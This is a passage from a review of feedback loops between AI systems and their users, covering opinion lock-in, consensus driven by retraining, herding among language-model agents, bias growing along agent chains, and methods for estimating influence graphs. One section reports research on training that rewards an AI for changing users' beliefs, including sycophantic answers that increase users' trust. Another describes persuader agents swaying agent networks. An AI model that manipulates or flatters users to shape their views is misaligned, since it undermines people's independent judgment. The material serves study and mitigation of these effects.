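Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if this gain is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is above 1. At a gain of 0.9, all the recycled copies of a measurement together weigh at most ten times as much as the first copy, so later measurements can still correct an early error. At 1.1, the copy that returns after 50 further trips weighs 117 times as much as the first. Early measurements then outweigh all later ones, and their chance errors become permanent.

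With 100 users, a and b each need to be only slightly above 0.1 for lock-in. But this assumes the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their views instead, a would be 1/(N − 1) and the gain would be b, so lock-in would occur only if users trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people discount large groups, and that a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns independently of its users.

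In the simulation, 100 copies of the small model GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority, which read all their statements and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, opinions on the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps, averaging about 0.5, and ended around 0.9.

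Averaging alone probably wouldn't take a divided group to 0.9. The shift could come from the model's own leanings, as in Probine and colleagues' networks of language models. A run in which the authority couldn't see the group's opinions would have helped separate the two explanations, but the main results don't include one.

### Diversity in real conversations

The real-world data come from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models through one website over a year. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far up the tree one has to go to find a branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.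 The main analysis covered only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts in users' messages fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among people talking to GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell among users of both models.

They also tested whether the trend bent downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent significantly downward at all three switches they could test. On one alternative measure, it bent upward at one of the switches, though not significantly. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, diversity was lower on all six measures after switches, but only two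 of those results were significant, and the one on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Even if the new versions caused them, a loop through users' beliefs is only one possible explanation. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it learned from. If it answers more fully, users may ask fewer follow-up questions. It may also attract different people or tasks. Messages to a chatbot are usually requests, so they can become less varied even if users' beliefs don't.

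The researchers suggest that the increases came from users discovering more things a chatbot could do. They considered whether people had moved specialised work from one model to the other, but thought this wouldn't explain the large difference in concepts about values. A company with its own chatbot could test the hypothesis better by randomly assigning users to different versions. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

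### How retraining can produce consensus

Beliefs can also converge when a platform only repeats people's own opinions to them. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, add such a platform to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, under which people keep some weight on their first belief and so go on disagreeing. Each round has three steps:

1. The platform shows each person content that matches its prediction of their opinion. The person's starting belief becomes a mixture of their innate opinion, s, and the prediction, with a weight of r on the prediction.
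2. People talk to each other under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with this mixture as the belief they hold on to.
3. The platform observes everyone's new opinion and uses it as the next prediction.

If people talk until their opinions settle before each retraining, the long-run result has a simple form. Let P be the weighted average of the opinions a person hears and λ the weight they give it. Once the platform has also settled, its prediction equals the person's opinion, x, so

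x = λP + (1 − λ)[(1 − r)s + rx]

Collecting the terms in x gives the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen rule again, with λ replaced by

λ/(1 − (1 − λ)r)

The platform therefore has the same long-run effect as making everyone more open to their peers, because each retraining replaces part of a person's innate opinion with an opinion that already includes their friends' views. With λ = 0.5, the three agents in a row from the earlier example settle as follows.

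| Weight on the platform, r | Effective λ | End agents | Middle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Wu and colleagues prove that opinions reach full consensus only in the limit where people start each round from the platform's prediction alone. When people give the prediction any less weight, the platform reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. If everyone has the same number of connections and the same λ and r, the average opinion doesn't change.

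The platform can also connect people who don't listen to each other. Suppose it can't observe some users and predicts that they hold the average opinion of the users it can observe. A user who ignores all their friends will still move toward that average if they give the platform some weight. Deliberate steering also spreads through the network. If the platform always shows one person the same slant, the effect on others increases with how much people rely on the platform. It reaches even someone who ignores the platform but talks to people who use it.

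These results depend on the platform returning people's opinions unchanged. A platform that exaggerates those opinions, like the one De Pasquale and colleagues describe, can push them apart instead.

### An AI that averages everyone's views

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer has a different effect. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this case. The authors, from MIT, Columbia and Dartmouth, add an AI system to the DeGroot rule. Everyone starts with an independent, equally reliable signal about some fact, so the best possible consensus is the plain average. The AI's output, a(t), follows a weighted average of people's current beliefs, m(t):

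a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

People in turn give some weight to the AI's output. A low ρ means fast updating. Beliefs always reach a consensus, and the question is how far that consensus lies from the plain average.

Suppose two-thirds of the population belong to a majority group, and any two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. A fair consensus would give the majority's signals a weight of 67 per cent. Without AI, they get 78 per cent, because people in the larger group have more connections and so more listeners. The AI's training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive then gives the majority these weights:

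| | Both groups give the AI a weight of 0.2 | Majority gives it 0.05, minority 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 78% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | 69% | 76% |
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 72% | 85% |

In the last column, people in the minority mostly adopt the AI's output, while people in the majority mostly ignore it. If the AI also updates quickly, it soon reflects mostly the majority's beliefs and passes them on to the minority.

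The main theorem concerns training weights that make learning better than it would be without AI, across a range of segregation levels and for every pattern of reliance on the AI. Almost no such weights exist when ρ is below a threshold, meaning that the AI updates quickly, but a range of them exists above it. Fast updating can still improve learning, as it does in the middle column, but an operator who doesn't know who relies on the AI can't then choose weights that are sure to help.

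Slow updating works in this model largely because the AI's first output averages independent signals, and a slow AI preserves that average. No new information arrives later, so the model includes no penalty for being out of date. If the facts changed, a slow AI would keep repeating the old ones.

Giving the minority more weight in the training data is not a reliable remedy. When both groups rely on the AI equally and only slightly, giving the minority more than half of the weight improves learning only at intermediate levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the groups have too little contact to correct the AI's bias.

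Local systems do better in an extended version with two topics, each known first-hand to only one group. Each topic has its own local AI, which learns only from the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Learning is better on both topics than without any AI. Replacing the local systems with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global AI uses the same training weights for both. If it gives the first group a weight of 0.7, it gives the second group only 0.3, even on the topic that only the second group knows first-hand. The local systems' advantage comes partly from assuming that their designers know which group is informed, and this may be hard to establish in practice.

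Beliefs can't grow without limit in this model because everyone takes averages. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, instead let sharing multiply errors, for example when false stories go viral. If people correct a fraction δ of errors each round, get a fraction μ of their information from AI, and multiply errors by α when they share them, their equations (before they add any regulation) imply that errors die out only if

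(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

With α = 1.2 and a third of information coming from AI, errors grow if people correct 10 per cent of them each round and shrink if they correct 20 per cent. In this model, the share of old data that the developer keeps for retraining doesn't determine whether errors grow. Keeping more can slow the growth but can't stop it.

### Influence as a side effect and influence that training rewards

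In all of these models, influence is a side effect, because nothing rewards the AI for changing anyone's mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training does reward a system for changing its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can get more clicks by learning what readers like or by making their tastes easier to satisfy, and training that counts only clicks may reward both.

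The usual reply is that ordinary next-word training provides no such incentive. Let L be the model's error, θ its parameters and D the data. If the model's outputs affect the data, the full effect of a small change in θ is

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂D)(dD/dθ)

The first term is the gain from fitting the existing data better, and the second is the gain from making the data easier to fit. Next-word training calculates only the first, because the text already exists when training begins. Retraining misses the exaggerated coin forecast for the same reason.

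The reply is correct about that stage of training, but it doesn't rule out influence. Wu's platform also fits only past data, yet it moves people toward consensus. The reply no longer holds when a model is rewarded for what happens after its output, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. If the reward depends on a whole conversation, an early message that changes the user's mind can raise the reward later.

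User ratings can reward an AI for influencing people, even with a single answer. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering, overly agreeable answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. A developer who trains on such preferences would reinforce these answers.

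An incentive can also come from outside the model's training. Krueger and colleagues built a test in which a selfish action gives a higher reward now but lowers the next one. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always choose the selfish action. But when the researchers added an outer process that periodically copied the more successful learners, some learned to give up immediate reward for higher rewards later. An operator who runs several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users creates a similar incentive, even if every version learned only to predict text.

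Their remedy, context swapping, regularly moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefits from changes it made itself. On a real platform, this could mean rotating users among versions and judging each version on users whom other versions had influenced. This would weaken the incentive to change people, but the side effects would remain. It would work less well if all the versions influenced users in the same way, since each would then benefit from the others' changes.

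## How groups of AI agents herd

When AI agents work in a group, they often treat each other's answers as evidence. Their agreement can then be weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that copied each other haven't checked the answer independently.

A guessing game shows how much information can be lost when agents copy each other. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn are red, and two-thirds of those in another are blue. Someone secretly picks an urn, and the agents take turns drawing a ball from it, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. Each agent hears the earlier guesses but sees only its own ball. If the evidence is otherwise tied, the agent goes by that ball.

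If the first two agents both guess the red urn, the third should do the same even after drawing a blue ball, since two red balls outweigh one blue. Every later agent is in the same position, so the balls they draw no longer affect their guesses. Economists call this an information cascade. A thousand unanimous guesses are then only as informative as the first two balls, which give odds of four to one. If the agents had guessed without hearing each other, a lead of ten guesses for one urn would have given odds of about a thousand to one. Even though every agent makes the best guess it can, one group in five ends up in a cascade on the wrong urn.

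*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that people copy less than this theory predicts. In a laboratory version of the game, run by Goeree and colleagues, people earned money for correct guesses. When about 90 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, the next guess was wrong 77 per cent of the time. That influence is strong, but not enough to sustain the error, because each new person sees a slightly smaller wrong majority.

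In general, an inferior option can stay ahead only if its share of the next choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group happened to choose it. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55 per cent of the next group will choose it. If the groups are the same size, its overall share drops to 75 per cent, so 45 per cent of the third group choose it. Its share eventually settles at 15 per cent. The loop has a gain of 0.5, and people's own taste is the stable signal.

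### Music Lab with people

The best-known test of herding is Music Lab, a website where Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several copies of the same music market for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). The 14,341 people who took part, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent world, where nobody saw what others had downloaded. The rest joined one of eight influence worlds, each with about 700 people, where they could see how many times each song had been downloaded in their world so far.

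Two experiments used this design. In the first, each listener saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, the influence worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, the influence worlds were feedback loops, because each download changed what later listeners saw. The independent world was an open-loop baseline, and a song's share of downloads there measured its quality.

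Downloads were more unequal in all the influence worlds than in the independent one, and ordering the list by popularity increased the inequality further. Salganik and colleagues also found that different songs became hits in different worlds. High-quality songs rarely flopped and low-quality songs rarely became hits, but the others could have almost any level of success. As with the Pólya urn, this variation would not have been visible in a single world.

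In their 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But when van de Rijt reanalysed the data, he found that the worse song's advantage shrank over time in all 20 pairs of songs where the reversal had favoured it. Among the second half of listeners after the reversal, the song originally ranked first beat the song originally ranked last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in another. The experiment ended before the correction was complete.

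Early errors in the original worlds' rankings also tended to shrink over time. The same reanalysis split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and in 15 of the 16 worlds the later half better matched the ranking in the independent world. This is probably because people tried fewer than four songs on average, so the first listeners missed many of the best ones. Later listeners used the counts to decide what to try, but mostly downloaded what they liked. The counts therefore helped listeners find good songs, though they also gave some weaker songs an undeserved lead.

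### Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They used an AI music generator to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents received the titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

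Each agent first saw all 48 song titles and chose four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn. An agent could not recommend a song it hadn't chosen, so the loop also had the selective observation that hurt quiet restaurants.

For each model, the researchers created 17 worlds:

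- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts next to titles in random order
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts next to titles in order of popularity.

That makes 168,480 agents in total. Each acted once and exchanged no messages with the others, but the set-up was still a feedback loop because recommendations changed the counts that later agents in the same world read.

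The table gives the average Gini coefficient of recommendations per song, with separate rows for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and other models.

| Population | Independent | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |
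| People in the original Music Lab | 0.187 | 0.153 higher | 0.311 higher |

Even without counts, the agents' choices were much more unequal than people's, probably because copies of one model have similar tastes despite their personas. Only the increase from that level is evidence of the loop. Under strong influence, inequality rose by 0.194 for the reasoning models, 0.311 for people and 0.443 for the other models.

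### Divergence and unpredictability

The Gini coefficient does not depend on which songs are popular. If one song gets 70 per cent of recommendations in the independent world and another gets 30 per cent, and an influence world reverses these shares, the coefficient stays the same. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an influence world's shares, p, are from the independent shares, q:

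D = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all the songs. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and about 0.34 for the reversed pair. All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people.

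Unpredictability measures how much parallel worlds differ. It is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds and then over all songs. Under strong influence, it was 2.4 percentage points across the 13 models, which is more than the average song's share of 2.1 per cent (there were 48 songs). For two typical worlds to match, about 57 per cent of the recommendations in one would have to move to other songs. For two random halves of the independent world, the figure is about 7 per cent.

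Reasoning models were again closer to people than non-reasoning models were. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people, while the non-reasoning models were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people.

Unpredictable results suggest that early choices matter, and the researchers checked this directly. They compared the later agents' choices with those of the first 30 agents in the same world. They also compared each world's final shares with the independent ones. These are some of the correlations under strong influence:

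| Population | With independent shares | With the first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| People | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.151 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents practically decided the outcome for the other 690. GPT-5's high figure in the last column is weaker evidence of copying, because its first 30 agents had much the same tastes as the later ones and would have partly agreed with them anyway.

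### Why the models' cascades lasted

Hashemi and colleagues applied the earlier-half and later-half test to the models and found no consistent correction. In the human worlds, the average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the first experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the second. In the model worlds, some rankings moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero.

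However, the change can be near zero because a model started far from its independent ranking and stayed there, as Gemma 3 4B did, or because it was never very far away and had less to correct, as GPT-5 did. The researchers also point out that longer runs might have shown some correction.

An agent that sees only titles can reasonably use the counts to choose songs, as human listeners did, because the counts show which songs others recommended after reading the lyrics. The harm comes if the agent's own recommendation also follows the counts, because it is then weak evidence about the lyrics. The agents saw the counts again when deciding whether to recommend each song, and the songs' popularity came up in every reasoning log from DeepSeek-R1. A useful further test would be to hide the counts once an agent has chosen its four songs.

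The researchers tested two other changes. Letting agents choose 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, though the more susceptible models were still more susceptible than the others. Making the non-reasoning models' outputs less random did not help.

More capable models herded less. Capability was measured by each of the 13 models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that higher-scoring models always diverged less. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The high scorers were mostly reasoning models and also differed in size and training, so it isn't clear which of these differences made them less susceptible. For example, GPT-5 nano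 and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models with a score of 19, but under strong influence DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model and GPT-5 nano did not.

The comparison with people is less exact than the comparison between models. People heard real songs, chose how many to try and downloaded them, whereas agents read lyrics, always tried four and made recommendations. The first human experiment also showed the songs on a grid rather than in a list. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

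Comparing the models with people may understate the models' susceptibility to popularity, because the two respond differently to list position. In independent worlds, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, but most models chose almost evenly from all positions. Part of the human herding under strong influence was therefore probably a response to position rather than popularity. This argument fails for the strong-influence worlds if seeing counts also makes models favour the top of the list. The weak-influence results would not be affected, because the order there was random.

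### Which model leads a mixed group

Every world in that experiment contained copies of a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed models of different sizes to find out which model's answer the group would adopt. In its naming game, agents repeatedly chose a label for the same object. The labels were meaningless five-letter strings, so there was no right answer, and the instructions did not ask the agents to agree.

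A typical group had eight agents running a large model, eight running a medium one and eight running a small one, with all three models from the same family. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard, and the researchers initially filled it with the label assigned to that agent's model. In each interaction, a randomly chosen speaker read its memory and gave one label, and a randomly chosen listener added that label to its own memory and dropped the oldest one. Listeners later became speakers, so an agent's label could return to it through other agents, forming a feedback loop.

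The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the group most often settled on the label of the largest or most capable model, followed by that of the medium model. The largest Gemma 4 model's label prevailed in 78 per cent of its trials, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In groups with only two models, the larger one's label prevailed in 67 to 83 per cent. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the shares were 39, 36 and 25 per cent, which is close to chance.

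The explanation starts from the fact that an agent moves the group only if what it says differs from what it has heard. If 60 per cent of an agent's memory is label A and it says A 60 per cent of the time, it passes on the mixture unchanged. Minegishi and colleagues fitted a rule for how far each model departs from this. With two labels, the chance of saying A is

m + w × m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

Here m is A's share of the memory and w is the model's "assertion strength", or how much it exaggerates the majority. For Gemma 4, w was 2.52 for the smallest model and 3.44 for the largest. With a memory that is 60 per cent A, the smallest would output A 72 per cent of the time and the largest 77 per cent. Both amplify the majority, the largest more strongly, like an urn with more than proportional reinforcement. Since each model's memory starts out full of its own label, the largest model keeps outputting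 its label more consistently, while the others shift toward that label.

Memory length also affected how often the largest model won. In groups of 24 Gemma 4 agents, it won 42 per cent of trials when agents remembered six labels, 83 per cent when they remembered 20 and 78 per cent when they remembered 40.

The researchers suggest that larger models exaggerate the majority because they are better at picking up patterns from their context, but they did not test this. They also estimated w from the same runs it is supposed to explain, so the good fit shows only that the account is consistent. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, the method could not distinguish the large models from the medium ones.

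Differences in the information available to agents may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Music Lab result, in which capable models followed the crowd less. In the naming game, an agent has only its memory, whereas in Music Lab it also has lyrics and a persona. A capable model may use whatever information is relevant more consistently. Comparing the same models on both tasks would test this explanation.

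Influence may also depend on whether agents can recognise a correct answer. Minegishi and colleagues cite work by El and colleagues in which agents with the correct answer had the most influence, and a study by Pappu and colleagues in which mixed teams beat their strongest member when correct reasoning was easy to recognise. When nobody can check the answer, adding cheaper models to a group may contribute little diversity, because those models tend to adopt the strongest model's view. An operator who wants separate opinions should collect them before the agents talk to each other.

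### Bias along a chain of agents

Many agent systems are pipelines, in which each agent adds to the output of the agents before it. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested whether a slight preference grows as it passes from agent to agent. They adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test for discrimination in models' decisions. They turned each decision, such as whether a patient should get a kidney transplant, into a choice between three people who differed in age, gender and race. An agent divided 100 per cent of its preference between the three and gave its reasons. The next agent read the scenario and those reasons, then did the same.

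The agents form a one-way chain, so no answer returns to an earlier agent. The experiment therefore measures amplification from step to step, not loop gain, although the paper refers to feedback loops.

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how uneven each answer was. For three options, it runs from 0 for an even split to 0.67 for complete certainty. In chains of four identical agents, the coefficient rose between the first and last agent for seven of eight models. With DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 0.133 to 0.186, roughly the change from a 45–30–25 split to a 50–30–20 split. With the eighth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell from 0.149 to 0.119. For five of the seven models with a rise, the largest increase came at the first handover.

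Different roles and layouts did not prevent the rise in unevenness. In one chain, the third agent was assigned to review the earlier answers critically, and its answer was more even than the second agent's for six of the eight models. But the fourth agent, which summarised the discussion, made the answer more uneven again for all eight. In tests with two DeepSeek models, the rise was smaller when each agent saw only the answer just before its own instead of the whole history.

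It is less certain that the growing quantity is bias, because the coefficient measures any strong preference, whatever the reason. In the transplant scenario, one model favoured a 50-year-old over patients aged 80 and 90 because the younger patient would probably benefit for longer, which many people would accept as a medical reason. The agents were also instructed to consider age, race and gender. The evidence for a demographic pattern is that the final choices of a DeepSeek-V3 chain favoured younger people, women and Black people across the 70 scenarios, but this doesn't show how much of the pattern was already present in the first agent's choices.

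A second example in the paper has the same problem. The researchers added a sentence to a visa scenario stating that young people are often responsible for innovative achievements. They describe the sentence as neutral, although it plainly favours the youngest applicant. The first agent's preference for that applicant was 40 per cent without the sentence and 60 per cent with it. The second agent raised it to 70 per cent, where it stayed. Most of the shift therefore happened before any agent had read another's answer.

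Li and colleagues also joined four groups of agents end to end to see whether the rise continues in longer systems. With GPT-4o, the coefficient was 0.067 for the first agent, then 0.133, 0.158, 0.156 and 0.160 after each group, so it almost stopped rising after the second. With GLM-4v, it was still rising over the last group, from 0.340 to 0.358. If an operator saved the final answer where the first agent could read it, the chain would become a loop. These figures suggest that the preference in such a loop might level off sooner for one model than for another.

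## How to build an influence graph and find the dominant loop

Influence can take only one path through a chain of agents, but most systems have several paths, some of which lead back to where they started. An influence graph shows these paths as weighted arrows. To build one, an operator chooses the nodes, decides what an arrow means, estimates the weights and then finds the loops.

### Nodes and arrows

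A node can be anything whose state can change, such as a user, a group of users, a model or a memory. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) makes every user and every content creator a node. Arrows run between users who influence each other socially, from creators to the users who see their content, and back from those users to the creators, who adapt to their audience. The recommender determines who sees whose content, and so which arrows connect creators and users at each moment, but it is not a node in this model. An operator who may want to disconnect the recommender should make it a separate node. Merging nodes hides the structure of any loop among them, because the loop becomes a single arrow from the merged node to itself.

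An arrow's weight is how much its target changes after one step for each unit of change in its source, when nothing else changes. Weights can have different units. If one weight is in clicks per list position and the next is in list positions per click, the units cancel when the operator multiplies the weights around the loop.

Weights should measure direct influence, but many tests measure total influence, which includes effects that pass through other nodes. *IF-MAP* (2026) measures total influence by rewriting one agent's prompt and running the whole system. *EDGE* (2026), which traces errors through a system of agents, comes closer to measuring direct influence. It repairs one error in a record of the agents' work and reruns what follows with every tool's output held at its original value, which excludes effects that would have passed through a tool. Total influence is useful for deciding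 which agent to improve first, but in a graph it would count loops twice, once in the weights and again when the operator multiplies them.

### Estimating weights from records

Exposure logs record who received what from whom. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), one or two agents in a network of 18 to 42 language-model agents tried to persuade the others on a policy question. The software logged the author, receiver and route of every post an agent saw. The researchers estimated how each agent's belief changed with the number of posts it had seen, directly or through others.

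When two persuaders competed, each direct exposure to a persuader's post was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 toward that persuader's position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds, these shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Relayed posts were usually associated with much smaller shifts, but among agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shifts for one persuader's relayed posts were as large as those for its direct posts. An operator who monitored only the persuaders would have missed this. Reading the agents' posts would not have been enough either, because only 0.18 per cent of messages openly reversed a position.

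With a single persuader, the estimated effect of an exposure was close to zero, although 69 to 83 per cent of agents in the sparser networks moved toward the persuader. This may be because the researchers set starting beliefs by network position. Agents near the persuader probably saw more of its posts, but they already agreed with it at the start, so they had less room to move. The researchers describe all these figures as associations, not causal effects.

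Statistical prediction infers influence from the order in which nodes change, so it needs no log of what each agent read. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) had 48 language-model agents exchange beliefs about medical statements. They measured an agent's outgoing influence as how far its neighbours moved in the same direction one round later, minus the same figure for a random comparison group to remove trends that affect everyone. Lasting differences in outgoing influence appeared when some agents ran on models fine-tuned for fields such as medicine or chemistry. Giving agents different job titles had little effect on how far the group agreed.

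With both methods, a common cause can look like influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so one friend seems to have influenced the other's weight. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that separating similarity from influence requires strong assumptions, measurements of the relevant traits, or both. Similarly, two AI agents that run on the same model and read the same article will probably change their answers in the same way. If one reads the article a round earlier, that agent will seem to have persuaded the other.

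Not knowing which posts a user read also distorts the weights. Suppose a user's opinion is 50 on a 100-point scale, and the user has one friend at 60 and four at 30. The user reads only the post from the friend at 60 and moves to 53. The friends' average is 36, so an analyst who assumes the user read everyone's posts would conclude that the friends had pushed the user away.

More often, the error makes influence look weaker. In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated people who ignored half of what they saw. An analysis that didn't account for this estimated influence at about half its true strength. In a second test, each person had read one friend's opinion, but the analysis used the average opinion of all their friends instead, and the estimate fell by 59 per cent. Allowing for unobserved attention improved predictions on 14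 of 15 real datasets from experiments, politics, social media and prediction markets. The researchers point out that their model measures how well friends' opinions predict a change, not whether they caused it.

### Estimating weights by changing an input

An operator who changes an input on purpose knows what caused the change, so a common cause cannot explain the response. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, use this method to measure how agents pass on values such as detachment or true friendship. An agent answers ten questions about a value, and another language model scores the answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they endorse it. To measure how easily others sway the agent, the researchers show it answers from five other agents, having pushed some of those toward an extreme. They then fit a straight line:

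y = bx + c

Here x is the average score of the five answers and y is the agent's own score. The slope, b, is the agent's susceptibility. If b is 0.6, raising the average by one point raises the agent's score by 0.6. If the agent gives the five sources equal weight, an influence graph would show this as five arrows into the agent, each with a weight of 0.12.

Averaged over 56 values, susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. It also varied widely between values for the same model. Susceptibility generally rose when the prompt told the agent to be open to others, and it rose when the five answers were more varied, even though their average score was mostly the same. A measured weight therefore holds only for topics, prompts and inputs similar to those used to measure it.

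To follow a change through a whole system, *ValueFlow* treats each call to an agent as a separate node. All the arrows then point forward in time, so the graph has no loops. An operator can recover the loops by merging the calls to each agent. System susceptibility is the average change in the final outputs divided by the size of the push. If the researchers push an agent from 6 to 10 and the final output moves from 5 to 6, system susceptibility is 1/4.

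In one test, the researchers pushed every agent in the first layer of a layered network, using values with susceptibilities of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer multiplies the push by the susceptibility, 94, 21 and 2 per cent of it should remain three layers later. The simulation showed the same order, with the push fading slowly for the first value and almost at once for the last. Pushing a central agent had more effect than pushing one at the edge, but the effect was smaller if the agent also heard from many others that the researchers had not pushed.

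The measure ignores the direction of each change, so random differences between two runs also count as influence. The researchers limited this by making the models' outputs as predictable as possible. An operator can also compare two runs that had no push to see how much they differ by chance.

A simpler test is to block a message. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) blocks one channel between two agents, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares five runs with the channel and five without it. The test can miss influence when messages overlap. If two agents send the same advice, blocking either message may change nothing, even though the advice decided the answer.

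The comparison run also has to give agents the same chance to reconsider, because models sometimes change their answers without hearing from anyone. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debating agents with copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answer in debate, reading the other agents' responses had often changed it before they wrote any reasoning. Asked for an answer at that point, 65 per cent already gave the new one, compared with 22 per cent of the agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone.

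| Method | What the operator needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs | A record of who received what | Common causes, and messages that nobody took in |
| Statistical prediction | Each node's history and its connections | Common causes, and not knowing who attended to whom |
| Perturbation | Permission to change inputs and rerun the system | Results that hold only near the tested conditions |

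Perturbation gives the best evidence but needs separate runs for each arrow. Records are cheaper and can suggest which arrows are worth testing.

### A three-node example

Suppose a platform has a recommender, its users, and an assistant with a memory of what users have told it. The operator estimates four weights:

- recommender to users, 0.9
- users to recommender, 0.8
- users to memory, 0.3
- memory to users, 0.2.

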